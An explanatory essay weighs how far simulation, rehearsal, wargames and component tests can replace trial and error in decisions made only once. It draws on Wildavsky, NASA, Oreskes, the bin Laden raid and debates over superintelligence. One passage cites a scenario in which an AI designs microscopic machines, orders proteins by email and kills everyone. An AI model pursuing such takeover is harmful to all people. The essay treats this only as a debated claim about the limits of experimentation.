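# Simulation, wargaming and rehearsal as substitutes for trial and error in unrepeatable decisions

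## Decisions that can be made only once, and the ways to practise for them

An unrepeatable decision is one that nobody can undo and retry, such as invading a defended coast or deliberately changing a planet's climate. Most cases are less absolute. A space agency could send another crew after a failed Moon landing, but the astronauts who died would have had only one attempt. People who face such decisions have practised with substitutes such as computer models, full-size replicas, colleagues playing the enemy, and single parts tested separately. They have to learn from this practice what they would otherwise learn from failure, and people disagree about how much of that they can learn this way.

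### What trial and error needs

Trial and error means learning by acting in the real situation, observing failures and trying again. The political scientists Morone and Woodhouse (1988) studied how American regulators handled nuclear power, toxic chemicals and other hazards. In *Averting Catastrophe*, they report broad agreement among scholars of decision making that complex problems require trial and error. Even the most careful analysis beforehand leaves so much uncertain that some errors will occur, and people improve their choices by noticing and correcting those errors.

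Trial and error works when failures do little damage, their effects show quickly, and another attempt remains. A software company that ships a faulty update on Monday hears complaints within the hour and ships a fix on Tuesday. Environmental policy often meets none of these conditions. Morone and Woodhouse point out that a single "trial" can cover the whole world and put billions of people at risk. Some of the damage is permanent or close to it. A contaminated aquifer, for example, may need centuries to regenerate. Feedback can also be very slow. Persuasive evidence of the harm done by the pesticide DDT took some twenty-five years to accumulate, and farmers kept spraying it in the meantime.

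Opponents, unlike chemicals, change their behaviour when somebody studies them. This also rules out trial and error, because a second attempt faces a different and usually harder problem. A burglar who sets off the alarm can come back the next night, but the house will have new locks. If the Allies had been thrown back in Normandy in 1944, the German defenders would have learned from the attempt too.

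The right substitute depends on which of these obstacles a planner faces. If failure would be too damaging, an inexpensive copy of the situation may be enough. If feedback is slow, the copy has to run faster than the world does, as a climate model does when it simulates a century in weeks or months. If there is an opponent, the practice has to stay secret, and someone has to play the opponent and fight back.

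### "Trial without error"

Giving up on trials has drawbacks too, which the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky spent years setting out. Days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the magazine *American Scientist*, attacked the rule that there should be no trials without guarantees against error, which he saw gaining ground in debates about technology. Trial and error lets people fail and improve by overcoming their failures, whereas "trial without error" forbids anyone to act until they have shown that nothing will go wrong. Wildavsky thought this demand impossible to meet, and wrote that the steam engine would never have survived such a test. To show that no harm will occur, one has to rule out every hypothetical harm, and these are endless compared with the harms that have occurred.

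Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), turned the contrast into a general theory. *Anticipation* means trying to prevent errors before they happen, typically through slow and central control over who may try what. *Resilience* is the capacity to recover from errors and come out stronger, and it develops through many small, quick trials. He judged resilience the better strategy in most cases, though he granted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm in advance. According to the sociologist James Short's review of the book, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people can predict well what will change and also know well what to do about it. If they have only one of these kinds of knowledge, he still favoured more resilience and less anticipation.

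Unrepeatable decisions fit this scheme badly. Planners may know little and still get no second attempt, and resilience does not help people who do not survive the error. Wildavsky had seen this difficulty ten years earlier in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978), which described a situation in which the slightest error could spread into catastrophe and concluded that people in it would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

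The 1979 letter leaves only theory for anticipating them: "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left." Wildavsky meant this as a warning, since he thought attempts to anticipate experience were costly and prone to miss what actually happens. Short was less gloomy about theory. He thought it at least arguable that predictions from experience fail largely because the theory behind them is missing, in which case basic science would improve safety more than further trials would. Their disagreement matters for simulation because a simulation of this sort is theory in a form that people can run.

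There are also options between waiting for disaster and forbidding the attempt. Morone and Woodhouse found that regulators made extensive use of deliberate testing to look for errors early and on a tolerable scale, and so prevented or limited some severe and irreversible ones. In all the forms of practice below, planners likewise try to make their errors outside the real attempt.

### The forms of practice

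A *simulation* is a physical or computed imitation of a system, used to see how the system would respond to an action. For example, engineers put a scale model of an aircraft in a wind tunnel to learn when it will stall. NASA's *Handbook for Models and Simulations* (2026) explains why the agency relies on such models more heavily than most industries do. An airliner manufacturer can reduce its risks through hours of flight tests, while NASA often builds a single spacecraft, at great expense, with few chances to fly it again.

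In a *rehearsal*, people carry out the planned action with real people and equipment, in a place where failure does less harm. Before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, for example, US Navy SEALs practised on a replica of his compound. The *2025 Ranger Medic Handbook*, a manual for army medics, describes the fullest version, the full dress rehearsal, in which every member of the unit performs their own tasks on the expected timeline. The people running a rehearsal can also add complications to see how participants react and to let them practise the alternate plans.

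Simulation and rehearsal overlap, and NASA classifies the kinds of practice between them by which parts are real. In *live* practice, real people use the real system in an invented scenario, as when trainees use a working defibrillator set to training mode. In *virtual* practice, real people use a simulated system, such as a flight simulator. In *constructive* practice, a computer simulates both the people and the system.

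A *wargame* is a model of a conflict in which human or AI players decide for opposing sides. For example, officers might move two rival fleets across a map while an umpire rules on the losses after each turn. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* names three essentials: players make decisions, something resists them (an active enemy, scarce supplies, poor information), and they face the consequences inside the game. NATO, however, uses the word only for games with human players and treats a contest between automated players as computer-assisted analysis.

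A *component test* is a real trial of one part of a system that nobody can try as a whole in advance. Before a rocket launch, for example, engineers can fire an engine while it is bolted to the ground. The engine and the flame are real, but the rest of the rocket is absent.

Two further terms describe how far to trust the results. *Fidelity* is how closely a simulation or rehearsal matches the real situation in the respects that decide the outcome. The bin Laden raid shows why the definition needs that last condition. The replica compound had a chain-link fence where the real one had concrete walls. During the raid, the first helicopter lost altitude as it came down into the courtyard, clipped a wall with its tail and crash-landed. According to Time's *The Last Days of Osama bin Laden*, the solid walls probably made the air beneath the rotor more turbulent, adding to the effects of hot weather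 and the weight of stealth equipment; an account from Nellis Air Force Base attributes the loss of control to the walls. A fence may well be an adequate substitute for a wall when men are practising an assault on foot, but not when a pilot is practising the descent, because air passes through a fence and is blocked by a wall.

*Validation* means checking a model's predictions against observations of the real system, as forecasters do when they compare yesterday's forecast with today's weather. *Verification*, in NASA's usage, means checking only whether the builders made the model they specified, so a verified model can still be wrong about the world. A model is validated only for a certain range of conditions, which NASA calls the domain of validation, and may predict badly outside it.

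Simulations of unrepeatable decisions are hard to validate, because the observations that would show whether they are accurate come only from the attempt itself. Planners have to validate against something else, such as a similar system, an earlier and milder case, or a more detailed model, and then argue that the resemblance is close enough.

### Repeatable parts of an unrepeatable whole

An action that people can take only once usually has parts they can repeat. A space agency may launch each probe only once, but its engineers can open the parachute a hundred times, and its programmers can rerun each piece of the flight software as often as they like. Before Trinity, the first nuclear explosion, the bomb's designers could repeatedly set off its conventional explosives without plutonium. Much of the skill in preparing for a single attempt is in dividing it into parts that can be tested separately,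 so that as many failures as possible happen in those tests.

Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice" is that the stability of the whole depends on risk-taking in its parts. He applied it to markets and public policy, where firms may fail so that an economy can adapt, but it suits engineering at least as well. Short cautions that although engineers can calculate how often an individual part will fail and add a backup, the chance of failure may rise in ways nobody has calculated when the parts of a complex system are closely coupled. A backup also helps only if it does not fail for the same reason as the part it replaces.

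### Flaws that a simulator cannot show

Suppose a plan has a 30% chance of containing a fatal flaw, and succeeds if it contains none. If the planners carry it out untested, it has a 70% chance of success. If they first run it in a simulator that lets them find 80% of flaws, and repair whatever they find, the chance that a fatal flaw remains falls to 6%, a fifth of the original 30%, and the chance of success rises to 94%.

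That figure holds only if the simulator could, in principle, reveal any flaw. Suppose half of all possible flaws lie outside what it represents, just as a rehearsal with a fence could not show the effect of solid walls. The simulator then cannot reduce 15 of the 30 percentage points of risk. The planners find 80% of the flaws behind the other 15, which leaves 3. The remaining risk is 15 + 3 = 18%, and the chance of success is 82%.

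Running the simulator for longer barely helps. If a second round of runs finds 80% of what the first round missed, the success rate rises to 84.4%. A third round raises it to 84.9%, and no number of further rounds can raise it above 85%.

In general, if $p$ is the chance of a fatal flaw, $c$ the share of possible flaws that the simulator represents, and $d$ the share of those that the planners find, then

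$$\text{chance of success} = 1 - p(1 - cd).$$

More runs raise $d$ but don't change $c$. Extending the simulator to cover three quarters of possible flaws, with $d$ still at 80%, gives 88%, which is higher than the narrower simulator could reach with any number of runs.

The problem is worse when planners run a simulation and find nothing wrong. A clean result cuts the chance of a fatal flaw from 30% to about 8% if the simulation could have revealed every kind of flaw, but only to about 20% if half the flaws could not have shown up. The planners cannot tell from the result alone which is the case.

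The share $d$ is easier to measure than $c$. Planners can estimate $d$ by planting known faults in the plan and counting how many the practice reveals. They cannot estimate $c$ this way, because they would have to plant faults that the simulator cannot represent, including some that nobody has thought of. NASA advises its engineers that what a model omits can matter as much as what it contains. To estimate what is missing, planners need evidence from outside the model, such as real tests of the parts or records of how earlier models compared with the real thing.

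These calculations are optimistic in some ways, since they assume that every repair works and creates no new flaw. They still help in judging when practice on a model has left few enough flaws undiscovered to act. That depends on what is at stake and on how much harm waiting would do, which is usually at least some. A commander might accept a 15% chance of failure for a raid that cannot wait, but hardly anyone would accept it for a decision affecting the climate.

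There are three main views on whether models and practice can replace real trials. The first is that a good enough model can, because it will miss few fatal flaws if scientists understand the system well and have validated the model over the conditions that matter. The second is that only real trials reveal what a model leaves out. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon took a similar view, and Wildavsky quotes him as holding that the world will always remain "the largest laboratory". The third is that practice prepares people instead of predicting outcomes. NATO Allied Command Transformation says that wargames are not predictive and values them for the experience and insights they yield. The helicopter pilot in the bin Laden raid had practised beside the wrong kind of wall, but according to Time he fell back on his training and avoided a far worse crash.

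## The view that a good enough model can replace trials

The best-known early statement of this view is in *Essay on probabilities* (1814), by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could analyse all of it. For this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", so it would never need a trial. Laplace believed that a molecule of air follows laws as strictly as a planet does, and seems unpredictable only because people know too little about it.

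He thought human minds would always remain "infinitely removed" from such an intellect, but that astronomy gave a faint idea of it. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one object and predicted it would return around the end of 1758. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would change its path, and predicted its closest approach to the Sun to within about a month. Their success rested on theory and old observations alone, since nobody can experiment on a comet.

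Modern holders of the view argue that experiments are only one source of information, and that a better reasoner can extract more from the information people already have, even without knowing the position of every object. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an extreme version of this argument in *That Alien Message* (2008), a story in which humanity works out much of the physics of another universe from a few messages, each made up of about four million flickers of starlight. After the first message, two rival theories remain, and people can't decide between them until a second message arrives ten years later. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used data very inefficiently.

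The argument is based on how much information it takes to identify a theory. One yes-or-no observation, or bit, can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. Singling out one theory among 100 million therefore takes about 27 bits, as Yudkowsky calculated in *Einstein's Arrogance*, because 2²⁷ is about 134 million. A single webcam image holds millions of bits. Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, would think of general relativity by the third frame of a film of a falling apple. He added that it might still favour Newton's theory at that point.

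Information only helps if it bears on the question. Near the Earth's surface, the predictions of Newtonian gravity and general relativity differ by roughly one part in a billion. For an apple that falls one metre, that is about a nanometre, while a webcam pixel might cover a millimetre. A webcam film of the fall could prompt a superintelligence to think of general relativity but could not show that it was true. People who can act only once need to know which theory is true.

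### Six ways to need fewer experiments

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), starts with the objection that however fast an AI thinks, it has to wait for the results of its experiments. It compares this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, only 2.5 times faster overall, because the shopping still takes an hour.

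Their answer is that thinking can shorten the hour in the shop too. They list six ways in which it can replace experiments or speed them up:

1. **Reuse old observations.** A good reasoner may realise that existing data already contain the answer.
2. **Find a faster test** that is about as reliable as the slow one.
3. **Run many weak tests in parallel.** If a quick test is right 70% of the time, the majority verdict of fifteen such tests is right about 95% of the time, as long as their errors are independent.
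4. **Combine tests.** An experimenter can vary many things at once and disentangle the results afterwards, which pays off when thinking is cheaper than laboratory time.
5. **Build quicker instruments.** Instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory one by one, for example, an AI might order a single bacterium engineered to make them all.
6. **Build a device that works whichever theory is true.** The designer takes the ten best guesses, works out what each would require, and builds something that copes with all ten.

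Only reusing old observations and building something that works under every theory avoid a new experiment. The other methods make experiments faster or reduce the number needed, which helps with an unrepeatable decision only if planners have something they can safely test. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the Human Genome Project as an example of intelligent people removing bottlenecks. It finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years. Here too, improved methods let researchers read DNA faster, but they still had to read it to learn the sequence.

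### Relativity, space probes and satellite clocks

General relativity is the main example of getting an answer from old observations. Yudkowsky and Soares write that Einstein's theory went eight years without a test on new data, until astronomers measured how much the Sun bent starlight during the 1919 eclipse. They argue that careful thinkers could tell much earlier that the theory was right, because it explained a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. Scientists gave it little credit for this because the Mercury data were older than the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares regard discounting older data as a crutch for people prone to hindsight bias and cheating, which a better reasoner would not need.

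Einstein finished the theory only in late 1915, less than four years before the eclipse. The count of eight years fits 1911, when he first suggested how to measure the effect and predicted a deflection of 0.85 arcseconds, according to American Scientist's *Judging Einstein*. The finished theory gives about twice that. Einstein corrected the figure by thinking further, without waiting for an eclipse, which supports the view. But in 1911 he could not tell that the figure needed correcting, and anyone who had based an unrepeatable decision on it would have been badly wrong.

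The older evidence was also mixed. Mercury's orbit supported general relativity, but astronomers could not confirm the reddening of sunlight it also predicted, because other effects obscured it. American Scientist describes the eclipse as something of a deciding vote. A reader of *Einstein's Arrogance* objected that most theorists who feel sure of their theories are wrong, so Einstein may have been lucky. We would have to count the confident theorists who were wrong to know how far to trust such confidence.

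Space probes are a better example of people replacing trials with thought. Software engineers release products that don't quite work and fix what breaks, whereas probe designers spend a long time getting the design right before launch. This shows that people can rely much less on trial and error when errors are expensive, but not that they can do without real tests, since engineers try out a probe's parts on the ground. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that probes carry general-purpose equipment so that scientists can run new experiments from Earth without launching another spacecraft, which means the designers expect to keep learning after launch.

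The satellite clocks are an example of a device that works whichever theory is true. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites had two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. In *Relativistic Effects on Satellite Clocks*, the physicist Neil Ashby instead describes a single clock with a correction that engineers could switch on, aboard a test satellite launched in June 1977. The engineers knew that a clock in orbit would need correcting for relativity, but they were unsure by how much or even in which direction, and some people doubted that the effect existed.

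They left the correction off for about 20 days and measured the clock. It ran fast by 442.5 parts in a trillion, within about 1% of what general relativity predicts. That is 38 microseconds a day. Light travels more than 11 kilometres in that time, so a navigation system could not have ignored the error. The switch let them launch before anyone had settled the question, but settling it took a real trial in orbit. Designers can also build such a switch only for a problem they have thought of.

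### What hands-on experience adds

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, offers a more general argument in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*. He treats a practical rule as a record that a certain action tends to achieve a certain goal in a certain environment. Someone who knows how the environment works, and what the goal is, can derive the rule without trying anything. If $E$ is the structure of the environment and $G$ the goal, then the rule is a function of these alone:

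$$\text{rule} = f(E, G).$$

Past attempts don't appear in the formula. They matter only when they reveal something about $E$.

His example is noughts and crosses. People who have just learned the rules can see, without having to lose any games first, that the centre is a good first move because it keeps the most options open. Four of the eight winning lines pass through the centre, three through each corner and two through each edge square.

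People have had some success in situations where failure is lethal, even though they could not learn from their own failures there. Ruthenis gives two reasons why experience nevertheless seems indispensable. It is usually the easiest way to learn how an environment works, and it produces quick intuitions that help in situations such as a brawl, where deliberate reasoning is too slow.

Several readers replied that planners don't have $E$ in practice. One pointed out that the essay named no major technology that people had developed without hands-on experience. Ruthenis answered that engineers could in principle build a rocket correctly on the first attempt by learning the relevant physics from small experiments, some of which would not involve rockets. They don't work this way because it would cost too much. Another reader argued that a superintelligence could not master an unfamiliar pinball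 table from a photograph, but might need far fewer games than a person if it could scan the table with sensors. Ruthenis took this as agreement, since scanning supplies the information without the usual practice. Both sides therefore accept that the information must be gathered somehow, but they disagree about how much of it people already have.

The best evidence that people may have missed a great deal in existing data is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Ruthenis points out that it largely solved the problem using existing datasets, so the data must have contained the answer and humans had failed to extract it. This is stronger evidence than Einstein's success, because AlphaFold has made many predictions that others could check. However, it learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over several decades, each a solved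 example of the same problem. Someone planning the first intervention in a planet's climate has no such set of solved examples.

### Designs that came before the means to build them

Engineers sometimes argue from known physics that a machine is possible long before anyone can build it. This is called exploratory engineering, and Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives two successful cases. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one first reached space. He derived the equation

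$$\Delta v = v_e \ln \frac{m_0}{m_1},$$

where $\Delta v$ is the speed the rocket gains, $v_e$ the speed of its exhaust, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ its mass before and after burning its fuel.

A rocket must reach about 11.2 kilometres per second to escape the Earth's gravity. Liquid hydrogen and oxygen can give an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second, so the rocket must start out 12 times as heavy as it finishes, if one ignores air resistance and other losses. With gunpowder, at about 1 kilometre per second, it would have to start out about 73,000 times as heavy. Tsiolkovsky could therefore rule out gunpowder and recommend liquid fuel without launching anything.

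The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke anticipated communications satellites by about 19 years. He proposed placing three at fixed positions above the equator, where they could relay radio, television and telephone signals to nearly the whole world. The law of gravity determines the height of the orbit, because a satellite must be about 36,000 kilometres up to circle the Earth in the time the Earth takes to rotate once.

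Epoch AI concedes that it selected these examples to make its point, and that the record might look much worse if it included all the failed attempts. It also claims only that such work can show a plausible route to a technology, which is not enough for an unrepeatable decision. Tsiolkovsky's equation shows that a liquid-fuelled rocket can reach space, but not whether a particular pump will seize or engine will explode. The engineers who built the first such rockets lost many of them finding that out.

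### Expertise as simulation

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, the AI researcher Kaj Sotala makes a more moderate case, drawing on research into human experts. These experts mostly recognise a situation as a familiar kind and know at once what to do. When it is unfamiliar, they mentally simulate what might be happening and what each action would lead to.

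One of his examples is a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was hotter and quieter than it should have been. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor then collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known was there.

AI could improve on both skills. According to Sotala, people's mental simulations usually handle about three causes and six steps, whereas computer models can include tens of thousands of variables. Even small improvements may help a lot. In one forecasting tournament, the best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others did 100 days ahead, though they probably didn't consider vastly more factors.

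Sotala accepts that expertise requires feedback but argues that records can supply it. Chess players improve by guessing a grandmaster's next move and then looking it up, and an AI could test its predictions of human behaviour against what people have posted online. He excludes fields such as physics, which would probably need new experiments. Most unrepeatable decisions are less like chess than like intelligence analysis, where he reports that experience helps little because each case may be unique and analysts often never learn whether they were right.

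He thinks no AI could make a single plan that covers every possibility, and expects AI's advantage to come from adapting faster than people as events unfold. Adapting quickly would help in an invasion that lasts weeks, but not with a bomb that works or fails within a fraction of a second.

### What the view requires

People who would rely on a model alone must assume two things. The first is that the data they already have imply everything else they need to know. This was probably true of the helicopter crash in the bin Laden raid. Engineers understood how a rotor's downwash behaves near a solid wall, and the planners knew that the compound had walls, so a good enough model could have revealed the danger. It would not be true of a sea mine that the enemy laid last night, because its presence can't be inferred from last week's charts.

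The other claim is that the necessary computation is feasible. The rules of noughts and crosses determine the best way to play, and a child can work it out. The rules of chess also determine the best way to play, but there are so many possible games that no computer has been able to work it out. Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* treats a procedure called Solomonoff induction as the upper limit on learning from data. The procedure considers every hypothesis that a computer could express, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and would need infinite computing power. Any real machine has to take shortcuts, and critics most doubt that these will be good enough for chaotic systems and molecular machinery.

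## The view that only real trials reveal what a model leaves out

A model can match every available measurement and still have the wrong structure. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) used this point to argue, in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, that nobody can prove that a model of a natural system is true. They wrote mainly about models of groundwater and rock chemistry, which US government scientists were using to assess a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

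Arithmetic is a closed system because every answer follows from the definitions of its symbols. A natural system is open, meaning its behaviour always depends on something that a description of it omits or only approximates. Even a pack of cards is open in this sense, because a player can calculate the odds exactly only by assuming that nobody is cheating.

Suppose a model predicts that a water table will fall by 20 centimetres this year, and it does. The model could still be wrong, because two mistakes inside it may have cancelled out, and a different model may have predicted the same fall. Oreskes and colleagues call this kind of match confirmation, which makes the model more probable without proving it. If the water table had not fallen as predicted, we would know that something was wrong, but we would still have to find out what.

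### Two models of one well

Imagine a town that pumps water from a well reaching 15 metres below the original water level. In five years the level has fallen by nearly a metre. One modeller assumes that the rock is sealed like a bathtub, so the level drops at a steady rate. Another assumes that a nearby river leaks into the rock, and leaks faster the further the level drops. After $t$ years, the fall in metres is

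$$\text{sealed: } 0.193\,t \qquad\qquad \text{river-fed: } 10\,(1 - e^{-t/50}).$$

| Years of pumping | Sealed rock (m) | River-fed rock (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 9.7 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 19.3 | 8.6 |

The models differ by at most a centimetre and a half during the first five years, a difference that a wet winter could easily hide. Yet the well runs dry after 78 years in the first model and never in the second.

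The first modeller chose the figure 0.193 because it fitted the record. Modellers call this calibration, and it can hide a mistake in a model's structure because the adjusted numbers compensate for it. In *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, Oreskes, a historian of science, compares calibration to the work of astronomers who kept the Earth at the centre of the universe and added circles upon circles to each planet's path. For decades their predictions were better than those of Copernicus, who had put the Sun at the centre.

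Machine learning has the same problem. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained systems that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used at the start of training. The systems did equally well on held-back examples similar to their training data, but their results differed when the test conditions changed.

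Those tests took place before anyone relied on the systems. The town, too, could drill a few boreholes beside the river to see whether the river was losing water, instead of pumping for 78 years. Both cases show that planners need new observations of the right kind, but not that they need a full trial.

### The record of forecasts

Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five cases in which hydrologists went back to check old groundwater forecasts. None of the forecasts was accurate. Some modellers had misunderstood the rock, and others had failed to foresee changes in the surroundings, including how much water people would later pump.

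Bredehoeft (2005), in *The conceptualization model problem*, estimated from limited evidence that new data overturned the basic picture behind a model in 20–30% of model analyses. Planners need this kind of outside evidence to estimate what their simulators leave out, and it suggests a serious but not hopeless problem. The true rate may be higher, since flaws go unnoticed when nobody collects the data that would reveal them. Bredehoeft did not think the problem made models unusable.

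Adding detail to a model only partly solves this problem. Oreskes describes a study of ecological models in which extra variables reduced systematic bias but increased uncertainty, because each variable added its own measurement errors. People can therefore have more confidence in a more realistic model even though its results are less certain.

She also disputes the lesson Laplace drew from astronomy. Eclipses are predictable because they involve only a few quantities, which hardly change, and because people have watched the sky for millennia and corrected their mistakes. Weather forecasters have improved in a similar way, with about 10 million forecasts a year in the United States to learn from. She claims that successful prediction usually comes after many failed predictions, so it is a product of trial and error.

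A forecast can still fail when an event is unprecedented. In early 1997 the US National Weather Service issued two flood outlooks for Grand Forks, North Dakota, of 47.5 and 49 feet. The town prepared for 51 feet. The river rose to 54.11 feet, higher than ever recorded, and caused $1–2 billion in damage.

However, the logical part of the argument is weaker than it seems, because a successful trial is also just one more confirming observation, and the next attempt may differ from it in some way that matters. Planners have to act on probabilities whichever method they use. The advantage of a real trial is that it includes whatever the modellers forgot.

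### "Thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, raised a similar doubt about intelligence in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium. He criticised the belief that an intelligent enough machine could solve problems such as ageing by thought alone. He argued that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions by reading all the existing literature, because the literature doesn't contain enough data. In his view, physicists a thousand times smarter would still need a particle collider. A computer can run a simulated cell at any speed, but scientists have to check the simulation against real cells, whose processes run at their own pace.

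Michael Anissimov replied in *Think Twice* (2013) that people often overlook what is in front of them. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight with people aboard was in 1783. He also cited an experiment in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits.

The balloon is a good example of an idea that came late for lack of thought. The portrait is a weaker example because the participants already knew what Napoleon looked like, so they only needed the 168 bits to pick him out from the faces they remembered. Half of them also got it wrong, and a 50% success rate would be poor for an unrepeatable decision.

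Anissimov also argued, as Yudkowsky and Soares later did, that a better reasoner would need fewer experiments and could run them faster. He described a laboratory robot that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. But he accepted that models would still need to be checked by real experiments. He and Kelly therefore disagree mainly about how many experiments are needed and how long they take.

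### Decades of trials

Nikita Sokolsky (2022), in *Contra EY*, tried to measure how much real-world work a new technology requires. He was answering a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI designs microscopic machines, orders the proteins for them by email and kills everyone before anyone can react. Sokolsky granted that people can work very fast when they build on earlier work. Moderna made its first batch of Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. Technologies without such a foundation took far longer:

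- Aircraft took 27 years from the Wright brothers' first work to mass production.
- Submarines took 63 years from an early working vessel to the first sinking of a warship.
- Vaccines based on messenger RNA took 36 years from the first laboratory synthesis to mass production.

He concluded that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could do without human hands.

Experiments were only part of these delays. Readers of the essay pointed out that for long periods few people wanted submarines, and that inventors often had to wait for better materials. One noted that some 200,000 aircraft served in the First World War, well before Sokolsky's date for mass production. His starting points are also questionable. He counts 40 years from Einstein's theory of relativity to the atomic bomb, but scientists discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938, less than seven years before Hiroshima.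 Sokolsky's dates alone don't support his conclusion, because he would also have to show how much of each delay was spent on trials that no amount of thought could have replaced.

### Does good simulation require P = NP?

Sokolsky's second argument, which he took from a commenter, was that an AI could avoid trials by simulating the physical world, but could do so efficiently only if P = NP or if it were lucky enough to avoid all the hard problems. P = NP, which most experts believe is false, is the unproved proposition that whenever a computer can quickly check a solution, it can also quickly find one. For example, a computer can quickly check that a delivery route visits 200 towns in under 5,000 kilometres, but nobody knows a method that always finds such a route quickly when one exists.

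This has some force as an objection to perfect prediction, but it is too strong as a general claim about simulation. The theory concerns the hardest cases of a problem, which a planner may never meet. A driver can also accept a route 2% longer than the best. Simulating a given design also doesn't require searching for the best one. The computer starts from the present state and calculates each later moment in turn. Smaller time steps give a more accurate answer but take longer, whether or not P = NP.

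The commenter's own example shows how engineers manage this trade-off. The chip company Nvidia had an AI system that did a calculation in three seconds that normally took three hours, with 94% accuracy. Engineers can use the fast version to try out ideas, then run the slow one before sending the design to a factory.

Chemistry is harder to simulate, because molecules obey quantum mechanics and exact calculations quickly become unmanageable on ordinary computers. One commenter, who simulates materials for a living, said approximations work quite well for many purposes. Another replied that chemists looking for better catalysts still largely try one substance after another.

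The best reply to Sokolsky was that a designer can choose designs that are easy to predict. If the energy needed to break a certain chemical bond varies by 5% in ways too complicated to calculate, the designer can apply 10% more than the usual amount. Where a calculation is unreliable, the designer can avoid depending on it or add a backup. If each mechanism has a 94% chance of working, a machine with two independent mechanisms that needs only one of them succeeds 99.6% of the time. But a machine that needs ten such mechanisms all to work succeeds only 54% of the time, so the designer has to keep the number of untested parts small.

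This reply works best for machines, because it requires a designer who knows roughly how large the errors could be and is free to choose the design. A general planning an invasion can choose where to land but has no choice of enemy, and people planning to cool the Earth have to work with the atmosphere, however complex it is.

### Practice that nobody recorded

A more recent version of the view, about skills, comes from Reed (2026), who argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that most tasks lack the necessary practice data. For instance, the internet is full of advice about negotiation but has few step-by-step records of negotiations. Programming is an exception because the code online is the work itself. Reed adds that learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no relevant examples.

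He doubts that simulation can replace real trials. An isolated AI would have to judge its progress by its own tests, and tests can be misleading. He reports that human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on one programming benchmark. Some facts, such as what customers will choose when they see a new product, may not exist until the customers choose.

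The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. This is a danger for anyone who uses a simulator to choose a plan. If a planner tests 1,000 equally good plans, and the simulator's scores have random errors that are typically 10 points, the winning plan will look about 32 points better than it is. The more plans the planner tests, the more these errors inflate the winning score.

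Reed's claim about data is less convincing. Relevant information can exist without recorded practice, as Tsiolkovsky showed when he worked out from mechanics what a space rocket would need. A computer can also generate its own practice when the rules are fully known. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself. Reed's main example is a twelve-hour board game for which he prepares for weeks, but his plans collapse within minutes. He says he is bad at the game, so a better player's plans might last longer.

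Reed expects AI systems to learn through years of use in the real economy, but an unrepeatable decision can't be practised that way. If people and machines could become good only at what they had practised in reality, nobody could be good at a first attempt.

### Where the missing facts would have to be

The view that only real trials will do assumes that the decisive facts often lie outside existing data and that tests of the parts often miss them. If such tests reliably found these facts, planners would not need to risk the whole operation. The helicopter crash in the bin Laden raid fits neither assumption, since known physics could have predicted it and a pilot could have discovered the problem by practising a hover next to a solid wall.

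Many of the failed groundwater forecasts meet both conditions, because nobody can learn from a borehole how much water people will pump twenty years later. A short trial could not have revealed it either. Better candidates for what only a trial can reveal are faults that appear only when all the parts run together at full scale, and unwritten practical know-how, which some scholars consider essential in designing nuclear weapons. Anyone who thinks such omissions usually decide the outcome should expect most first attempts to fail, however thorough the preparation.

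## The view that practice prepares people instead of predicting outcomes

Soldiers, wargame designers and flight controllers mostly accept that any model will leave out something important. They practise anyway, because they expect to be surprised and want people who recover quickly. On this view, a rehearsal can succeed even if the real event goes differently, as long as the participants cope better than they would have without it.

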